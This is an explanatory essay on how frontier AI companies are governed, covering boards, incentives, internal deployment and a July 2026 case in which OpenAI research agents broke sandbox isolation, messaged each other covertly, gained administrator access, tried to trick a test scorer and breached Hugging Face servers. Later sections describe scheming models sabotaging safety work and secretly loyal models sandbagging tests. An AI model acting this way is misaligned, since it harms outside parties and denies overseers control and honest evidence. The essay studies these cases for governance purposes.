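# Governing the developers of advanced AI: institutional constraints on AI companies and their limits

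## What it means to govern the developer

Governing AI developers means using rules, institutions and internal arrangements to constrain the organisations that build advanced AI and the people who run them. Most AI safety work instead tries to make the AI systems themselves behave well. Frontier developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted only five to ten firms in the United States that build the most capable systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

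### The system and its developer

Governing the developer of an AI model means constraining who decides to train, use, release or pause the model, what evidence they base the decision on, and to whom they answer for it. This differs from governing the model itself, which includes testing whether it will help someone plan a cyberattack, training it to refuse, filtering its output and building a way to shut it off. People inside the company still decide who orders the test, how bad a result must be to stop the launch, whether the test can be skipped when a rival is about to release something, and who may use the off switch.

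Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control exists if someone can monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. They give the example of Anthropic's published rule that its models must never resist being shut down. They think this is the right rule for the model, but point out that it leaves open who can shut the model down and who is accountable if nobody does. Each kind of control is weak without the other. A board with full authority to halt a project cannot respond to a problem its engineers have failed to notice, and a working shutdown mechanism is of little use if the person authorized to use it hears of the problem a month late.

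Most important decisions also come well before a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe release as the last of possibly hundreds of decisions, after choices about which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Ball and Ramakrishnan add activities unrelated to any model's properties, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. They conclude that the law should place duties on the company rather than on particular models, an approach known as entity-based regulation.

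*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats governance of the organisation as a foundation for other measures, not a substitute for them. Such governance has little effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or on development spread across many small contributors. It can favour established firms if it takes the form of a licence, and it can become mere paperwork.

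### Who "the developer" is

The developer is usually a company, but it may be more than one legal entity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the incident described below, named two defendants: the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

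Power is spread unevenly inside an AI company. The board can typically appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who sets priorities and may have the final say on a launch. Staff run the training and respond to alarms, so an engineer on call overnight may in practice be making the developer's decisions.

Investors do not manage AI companies day to day, but they have expectations of the companies they fund. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They argue that investors who commit capital on this scale are betting on speed and will not let companies slow down. This argument is about incentives and does not show that any investor has blocked a pause. A government could also be the developer if it ran its own project, and the body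 that would normally supervise the developer would then need supervision itself.

The effect of a constraint depends on who in the company it binds. A chief executive's promise may lapse when that person leaves, and a duty on the board does little if staff don't tell the board about problems.

Three terms recur in everything that follows:

- A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. It might provide, for instance, that a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks must have certain protections before anyone outside can use it. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.
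- A **system card** is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards.
- **Internal deployment** is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before the public gets it and sometimes without the public ever getting it. A system card normally accompanies a release, so a model that stays in the building may never have one.

### Four questions for every instrument

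Corporate structures, voluntary commitments, laws, audits and lawsuits look very different from one another. The same four questions make it possible to compare them:

1. Who sets the standard that the developer must meet?
2. Who sees the evidence of whether it has met it?
3. Who judges that evidence?
4. Who can impose a consequence if the judgement is bad?

In company accounting, oversight is mostly divided among separate bodies. A standard-setter writes the accounting rules, an auditor examines the books and gives an opinion, and a regulator or court can punish fraud. A frontier AI developer can fill all these roles itself by writing the safety framework, running the tests, interpreting the results and deciding whether to hold the model back.

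Filling only some of the roles from outside may change little. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on how regulators might oversee these firms, describes an outsider who sees everything but can do nothing as a "well-informed spectator" to a catastrophic failure. Rosenbacke and colleagues think independent evaluators are in roughly this position today, since they can look and warn but cannot stop anything. A missing standard is just as damaging, because an inspector then has nothing to inspect against. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in mid-2026 that no law in force or current proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks of frontier AI.

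### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

One case shows how these roles work in practice. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing several research models as agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers, and OpenAI intended most of the agents to have no contact with one another. One test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran this test without some of the safeguards used in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

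The first signs of trouble came in mid-May, two months before the attack. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet when they should not have been able to, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline, revoked credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew of. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July.

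By 8 July the agents were in contact again and back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and ran code on 41 of its servers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) later reconstructed much of what the agents had done. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

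Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and said it did not know which model was behind it. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

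Meanwhile, agents were still at work inside OpenAI's own research network, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of machines on 19 July. An alarm went off that day, but nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face until 20 July, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, so the two companies had probably been investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

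### Why testing the finished model would not have helped

Developers are usually expected to test a finished model for safety and then decide whether to release it. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models involved in this incident as "pre-release", and a week later it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. A rule that no model may go on sale until it passes a test would not have applied to that model. Greenblatt (2026) estimates, in a summary of the full investigation, that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The harm also came from the testing itself, so more testing of the same kind, under the same conditions, would have meant more exposure.

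A test of the product as customers receive it would probably also have been reassuring. OpenAI reported after the incident that the instructions and software surrounding the models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its automated review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are the company's own measurements, and confirming them was outside the remit of Wijk and colleagues. If they are right, a good result for the product would have been accurate, but it would not have covered the model that the company was running elsewhere under quite different conditions.

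Those conditions caused much of the damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with very large reasoning budgets kept working on problems that may have had no solution, and found each other while doing so. Examining agents one at a time, on tasks they could finish, would have missed most of this.

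This was partly an engineering failure, and better isolation might have prevented it without any change in governance. Most of the remedies OpenAI announced are technical. But people at the company also made decisions that no test score could have settled. By late May they had seen that the isolation was leaking, in June they had an alarm and let the run continue, and in July they resumed testing within two days of finding a serious compromise.

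A better decision might not have been enough. The prototype had trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents became more common over a training run that contributed to the prototype. The company believes the behaviour carried over from exercises that trained agents to work together. Halting one run on 27 June would not have undone that training. OpenAI concedes only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

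### The four questions put to the case

OpenAI set its own standard. It wrote the Preparedness Framework, designed the sandbox, chose which safeguards to switch off, and had its own staff judge whether an alarm was serious enough to end a run. If ARI is right about the law, no one outside the company had set a level of containment it was required to meet.

No one had all the evidence. A team inside OpenAI knew about the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the outage of 5 July did not. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but could not tell from them whose model was responsible. Other developers may have known no more about what their own models had done. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models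 had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had these records, but it searched them only when prompted by another company's scandal.

Outside researchers then examined what OpenAI agreed to show them. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, unpaid, with more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The agreed scope covered mainly 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own network and the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from what the researchers published, although they reported no important unexplained redactions. OpenAI had first explained the attack as a search for the test's answers. Even with their limited access, Wijk and colleagues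 found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. In September OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

At that stage, there was an independent judgement of the agents' conduct but not of the company's. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted OpenAI's assurance that the review had external advisers and was overseen by the company's own Safety and Security Committee. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since urged companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's findings.

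OpenAI imposed the quickest consequences on itself. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the work that used the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. These were real sacrifices, but they were voluntary and came after the damage. Wijk and colleagues had no power to order anything. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and its chief executive later said he saw no malicious intent. That left public authorities to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general in August, and California's lawsuit followed. OpenAI responded, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

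## Why those who build AI might need constraints of their own

OpenAI answered California's lawsuit by saying that every major AI laboratory has run into the same problem. If so, the cause probably lies in something these companies share, not only in OpenAI's mistakes. Four possible causes are a developer's incentives, its role as judge of its own work, its internal use of models, and the power advanced AI could give whoever controls it. The argument for each rests on its own premises, so someone who finds the argument about power far-fetched can still accept the one about incentives.

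### Incentives

The argument from incentives has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer keeps much of the gain from moving fast.
2. Other people bear much of the harm if its haste causes an accident.
3. A developer that slows down alone loses business to its rivals.
4. So each developer will take more risk than the public would choose, and perhaps more than the developers would choose if they could decide together.

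In an example with invented numbers, two companies compete for a market worth 10 units of profit. Each can be careful, spending extra months on testing and containment, or fast. If both move at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. A careful company causes no accidents. A fast company has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs 100, of which it pays 10 and the public pays 90. On average, being fast therefore costs the company 1 and the public 9.

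| Choices | Company A | Company B | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A fast, B careful | 7 | 2 | −9 |
| Both fast | 4 | 4 | −18 |

If B is careful, A gets 7 by being fast and 5 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 4 by being fast and 2 by being careful. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both end up with 4, and the public loses 18. Each would have had 5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

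In the example, speed gains a company 3 units of market share and costs it 1 in expected damages, because it pays for only 10% of the harm it causes. If it had to pay for more than 30%, it would do better to be careful. A mutual promise to be careful would also help, but either company could gain 2 by secretly breaking it, so the promise is worth little unless each can check on the other.

At least one leading developer accepts the premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. In an earlier essay he had called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", according to Quartz. Yet Anthropic has filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, and its rival xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its own work, according to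 Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This need not be hypocrisy. As the table shows, a company that sincerely prefers the outcome where everyone is careful still has reason to be fast until something binds its rivals. A chief executive's call for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do on its own.

The argument depends on its assumed payoffs, and real payoffs may favor safety more. Companies that have accidents lose customers and staff and pay legal fees. Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" by getting AI companies to compete on safety. In the example, this would work if customers valued safety so much that a company gained less than 1 unit of market share from speed. But customers can reward only the precautions they can observe. They notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they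 can't tell whether a training run is securely contained.

Profit now influences basic research as well as products. According to an essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, while by 2022 all but three of the dozens of significant models came from industry. The essay concludes that the actors best placed to regulate AI least want to do so.

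### Judging one's own work

A company could face mild competition and still be a poor judge of its own models:

1. Evidence about whether a model is safe enough is always incomplete, so someone has to use judgement.
2. The developer makes that judgement, and it profits if the answer is yes.
3. People with a stake in an answer tend to lean towards it, often without noticing.
4. So outsiders should not rely on the developer's verdict alone, even if everyone who reached it was honest.

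Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values they should have and tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, praises the document but argues that it is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great, the tolerant eighteenth-century king of Prussia whose good intentions did not bind his successors. A stock-market listing, a takeover or a new chief executive could similarly change a company's values.

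In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the conflict of interest more bluntly. He writes that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes to slow, and is telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

There is first-hand evidence that money can influence this kind of judgement. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI were negotiating over who would control a new for-profit company. Two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, to their credit, admitted in an email to the other two that the prospect of a financial return within a few years had been driving their decisions. They said they had almost signed without pressing the question of control because they thought their own shares were good enough. OpenAI (2024) published the email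 as part of its dispute with Elon Musk, one of the recipients.

A developer can fairly say that it knows more about its models than anyone else. That is a good reason for it to supply evidence about them, but not for it to decide what the evidence means. Drug companies know their drugs best and still need a regulator's approval to sell them. Finding a competent outside judge is the harder problem. *The Enlightened Absolutists* concedes that no outside body yet has the technical skill to evaluate frontier models.

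### Harm before there is a product

Competition and public scrutiny mostly bear on what companies release. The argument from internal deployment is that serious harm can come earlier:

1. The most capable models exist inside the developer first, sometimes for many months.
2. There they may run with weaker safeguards and wider access than any customer's version.
3. Outsiders see almost nothing of this use.
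4. So harm can arise where the outside checks are weakest, before there is a product to test or withdraw.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, collected the little public evidence that AI companies hold systems the public can't use. OpenAI had its GPT-4 model in-house for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early 2024. Another company, Safe Superintelligence, says its only product will be a safe AI far beyond human ability, which implies that it will keep every earlier model in-house.

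Stix and colleagues expect such periods to get longer. Once a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff, the company may gain more by using it than by selling access to it. Keeping the model private also denies it to competitors. Public pressure to slow down could also lead companies to keep models private. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The strongest models would then still be in use, but fewer people would be able to see them.

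The second premise partly describes ordinary practice. Developers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because nobody has trained them to refuse harmful ones. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that an internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which an outside customer's chatbot can do. Employees may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that govern how a model behaves. The company has less reason to invest in safeguards for internal systems, since no customer sees the result.

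A released model produces warning signs whether or not its developer wants them, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals look for faults. Kwon and Casper note that a model used only inside the company produces none of these signs. They describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know where to look, but can get it only by looking.

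Stix and colleagues are most concerned about what could happen when a developer uses its models to build their successors. The models write code and run experiments to produce a better model, which then takes over the same work. As this cycle speeds up, people have less time to review each step. A scheming model, one that appears cooperative while secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could sabotage safety research or gather computing power for itself. It might also pass its goals on to later models, and the problem would become harder to find with each cycle.

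Stix and colleagues admitted in 2025 that much of this was speculative, because there was no public evidence of what internal models were allowed to do. The Hugging Face incident has since provided one clear case of a research prototype causing harm outside the company that built it. One case cannot show how common the problem is, and keeping a model internal can be the cautious choice. Stix and colleagues commend OpenAI for holding back Voice Engine while it studied the risks. But the argument does establish that oversight needs to begin before release. Kwon and Casper point to industries where it starts earlier. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the regulator before testing begins.

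### Power

The remaining argument would apply even if AI models worked exactly as their developers intended:

1. An aligned AI system does what someone intends, and alignment alone does not settle whose intentions count.
2. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and their refusal has been a check on leaders.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of those people.
4. The leaders of a frontier developer have great influence over whom its AI obeys and who may use it.
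5. So a safe and obedient AI could still help a small group seize power, unless something constrains the people who control it.

OpenAI's founders discussed this worry before any of today's AI products existed, when the company was a small nonprofit laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than people. In June 2015, before OpenAI was announced, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, proposed in an email that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people, including Altman and Elon Musk, would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. The email appears in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a collection of emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

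By 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. Musk wrote that September that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He imagined having a quarter of the influence on a board of perhaps sixteen people. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him that the structure gave him a path to absolute control of AGI. They reminded him that he feared a dictatorship by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and said that they shared this fear. They therefore objected to any arrangement that would let Musk make himself a dictator if he wanted to. They also said they could not fully trust Altman's judgement, because they did not understand why he was so keen to be chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

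OpenAI published these emails to win an argument with Musk. They show that the people closest to the project distrusted one another's future intentions and did not think promises would be enough. The emails do not prove that Musk or anyone else planned to seize power. Brockman and Sutskever also rejected Musk's assurance that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual.

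### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar developed this worry into a detailed threat model in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a person or small group relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. The threat model assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI in 2025 was far from this capable, but the report cites many researchers and industry leaders who think such AI is plausible within five or ten years.

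Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought identifies three ways AI could remove this dependence on other people.

**Singular loyalty** means that AI systems openly obey one leader. Human workers are loyal only conditionally, and some will refuse a plainly illegal order. AI systems that replace them will refuse only if someone has designed them to. This could happen without a plot. Forethought imagines a developer that replaces its senior engineers with an AI trained to follow all legal instructions. Some staff want it to have ethical limits as well, but management decides that these would harm productivity. In a second scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign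 rival buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict. In both scenarios, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out.

**Secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition, built into a model, to serve a particular person or group. A leader who relied on singular loyalty would still need institutions to accept AI that openly answered to one person. With secret loyalty, institutions could accept such AI without knowing whom it served. A chief executive whose engineers were already obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them helped design secretly loyal military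 systems that passed every security test. At present, such a plan would need many skilled people who might object or report it, but the chief executive would not need their help once AI could do the work.

**Exclusive access** means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to shrink as costs rise and as AI begins to speed up its own development. Access may also narrow within each project, since a company might keep dangerous capabilities from most staff while its chief executive insists on using them without monitoring. Here AI takes the place of experts. Building a secret arsenal once required engineers and factory workers, any of whom could have revealed it. A person with sole use of millions of expert AI systems could have them design weapons, hack into an army's robots or plan a political campaign to dismantle a constitution.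 This route does not require governments to have adopted the company's AI.

Openly obedient AI systems, secretly loyal ones and a lead in AI capabilities can reinforce one another. Openly obedient systems can build secretly loyal ones, and a secretly loyal model can perform badly on purpose when outsiders test it, which hides how far ahead its owner is.

Forethought describes how a coup could happen but doesn't show that one is likely. It says that deception trained into current models is basic and easy to discover, and it expects detection to improve. The risk therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the leading developer gets. Auditors, rivals and government agencies can search for hidden loyalties and defend their own systems if they have AI of similar strength, but they may be unable to do either if one project is far ahead. Forethought thinks safeguards such as audits for secret loyalty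 could make the risk very low if they are in place before the capabilities arrive. It also warns that a head of state could use the same methods as a chief executive.

### Objections to constraining developers at all

Competition is only a partial check on AI companies, though some people think it is enough. They point out that several companies are at the frontier, that customers and staff can move between them, and that each has reason to publicise the others' failures. They are right that while the companies stay roughly level, none can dominate the rest, let alone a country. Forethought agrees that the risk of a coup is much higher with a single project, and it advises governments not to merge the companies unless other dangers require it. But it thinks executives at one of several leading companies could still seize power, partly because each company keeps its newest models to itself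 for months. Competition is a weak check on the problems raised in the other arguments, or part of their cause. Rivals are a company's reason to hurry in the payoff example. They also can't expose what they can't see in one another's research networks. The case for competition does count against rules so expensive that only the largest companies survive them.

A second objection is that constraints hold back careful companies and let careless ones take the lead. Altman used similar reasoning in May 2015 when he wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Amodei now applies it to countries, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. In *Regulating AI Development*,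 Koonin (2026) calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication" presented as precaution.

This is a strong case against one company or country slowing down alone. It is weaker against rules that cover every developer in a country, because these do not change who is ahead among domestic rivals. It is weaker still against measures that take little time, such as keeping records or requiring two people to approve a dangerous action. *The Enlightened Absolutists* suggests that a company could also promise to give an outside body the power to halt its work, on the condition that named rivals do the same. The reasoning is also weak because every developer can believe it is the careful one. Altman used it to justify a competitor to Google, Musk founded a competitor to OpenAI after leaving it, and each new company gave the others another reason to hurry.

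Others accept that developers need watching but think misaligned AI is the larger danger. If nobody can control a superhuman system, it hardly matters who owns it, and effort would be better spent on making models safe than on company boards. But the same companies decide how much to spend on safety and when to stop development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Forethought adds that the risk of a coup remains whether alignment succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, someone can align AI to a few people. If it fails without anyone noticing, a would-be ruler might stage a coup with AI that later takes power for itself.

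The two dangers can still require opposite measures. Sharing powerful capabilities widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives more people the means to do harm. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing the riskiest capabilities among many people inside a developer, its auditors and the branches of government, without releasing them to the public. Someone who worries mainly about misuse or loss of control may think even this gives too many people access.

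The last objection is political. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official at the Hoover Institution, thinks sustained restraint on AI development is "probably unsustainable". He gives three reasons. Training an AI model leaves no trace like the factories and materials that nuclear inspectors look for. Countries keep agreements that require little sacrifice and abandon those that require a lot, and a lead in AI brings military as well as economic power. Above all, AI has benefits that nuclear weapons lack, so a government that restrained it for long would face opposition from doctors, farmers, teachers and eventually patients. The first reactions to Amodei's proposal support Koonin's view. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese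 AI.

Some of Koonin's evidence applies better to the wider spread of AI than to frontier developers. He says a bedroom can serve as a laboratory, but Ball and Ramakrishnan found that only a handful of American firms build the most capable systems. He also warns that a company could escape supervision by moving abroad, but this would be harder for one with a pending American stock-market listing than for a small research group.

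Koonin still wants governments to oversee developers. He would require those operating in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to make these available in confidence to a government body. He sees merit in supervising AI companies somewhat as bank examiners supervise banks, with continuous contact and the power to require changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He warns that such duties can decay into "compliance theater". He argues against the hope that rules can stop or slow the technology worldwide, but most of the constraints that the four arguments support do not depend on that hope.

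## Boards, trusts and ownership

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, so it is the obvious body to stop a release that the chief executive wants. Whether it would depends on who appoints the directors, who can replace them, whom they owe duties to and what they know about the company.

In an ordinary American company, stockholders elect the directors and can sue them for neglecting stockholders' interests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, point out that this gives a board little reason to put safety ahead of profit. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors are supposed to favour returns to stockholders over safety when the two conflict. Delaware courts give directors a lot of leeway, so a board may choose to be careful but is not required to.

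A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors serve a stated mission, usually choose their own successors and cannot pay out profits. This removes pressure from investors, but it also rules out most investor money and leaves nobody to vote out a bad board. A public benefit corporation can raise money in the usual way, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the form does little by itself. A company bent on profit can claim that its directors weighed the public's interests, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue over whether they did.

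OpenAI and Anthropic therefore went further and gave the power to choose some or all of their directors to a body with no claim on the profits. This arrangement has precedents, especially in Denmark, where charitable foundations own many large businesses. Studies generally find that these businesses do about as well financially as comparable companies, often while taking less risk. There is less evidence on whether they also do less harm, though McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe it as favourable. None of these businesses had to raise as much money as a frontier developer does.

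### OpenAI as a nonprofit with a for-profit arm

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that planned to fund itself through donations, but it did not raise enough. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. Investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times for the earliest investors), and any returns above this cap would go to the nonprofit. Several layers of companies separated the nonprofit from the business, but the nonprofit's board controlled them all and chose its own members.

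On paper this was a strong constraint. The directors owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, and they could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's approval. That included Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied the computing power OpenAI needed to train its models.

The directors used that power on 17 November 2023, when four of the six voted to remove Sam Altman, who was also on the board, saying he was "not consistently candid" with them. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts that they believed this threatened OpenAI's mission. Microsoft quickly offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, so that they could rebuild the laboratory there. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal,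 was one of the signatories. Investors also pressed for Altman's return.

Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting board seat, which it later gave up. Over the following year, according to Caputo, almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left.

OpenAI's directors lost because the company's value lay in staff who could resign and in computing power that another company owned. No court or investor had overruled them. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the board would have controlled an organisation that could no longer train a frontier model.

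The episode is still an imperfect test of whether a board can stop something dangerous. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour rather than a specific reckless decision, and they gave the staff very little evidence. Employees might react differently if a board showed them a documented danger. The staff might also have been less united if fewer of them had owned stakes whose value depended on the company surviving the crisis.

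### The recapitalisation of October 2025

By late 2024 OpenAI was considering a plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control and make it a public benefit corporation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warned that this status would be a "fig leaf". The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had the power to object because they supervise charities in their states. After talks with both, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

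OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025 turned the nonprofit into the OpenAI Foundation and the business into OpenAI Group PBC. It also removed the caps on investors' returns. The foundation kept special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the company and remove any of them.

The OpenAI Foundation owns a minority of the company, but its control does not depend on the size of its stake. At the recapitalisation it received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft had about 27%, down from 32.5% before recent funding rounds, and employees and other investors held the other 47%. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. If all of this money bought new shares and the foundation bought none, its stake would have fallen to about 22%. SAN puts Brockman's stake at about $30 billion.

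The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions. The most important for safety were these:

- When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they must consider only the mission and must disregard stockholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can examine how OpenAI develops and deploys models and can require extra safeguards. It can halt a release even if the company's own safety framework would allow it.
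- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and see its safety information.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are stricter than public benefit status alone, which would let directors trade safety against profit. They also give someone other than the board the power to stop a release without having to dismiss anyone. Because OpenAI made these promises to public officials, it can't quietly drop them as it could its own policy.

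The foundation and the company are less separate than they look, however. When the recapitalisation took effect, every foundation director except Kolter, including Altman, was also a director of the company. Foundation directors who thought the company was moving too fast would often be judging decisions they had helped to make. The power to halt a release is also of limited use against harm from internal deployment, such as the Hugging Face attack. The committee could have demanded better safeguards for the tests, but only if someone had told it in time that the existing ones were failing.

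### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI's nonprofit $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce the company's original mission in court. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

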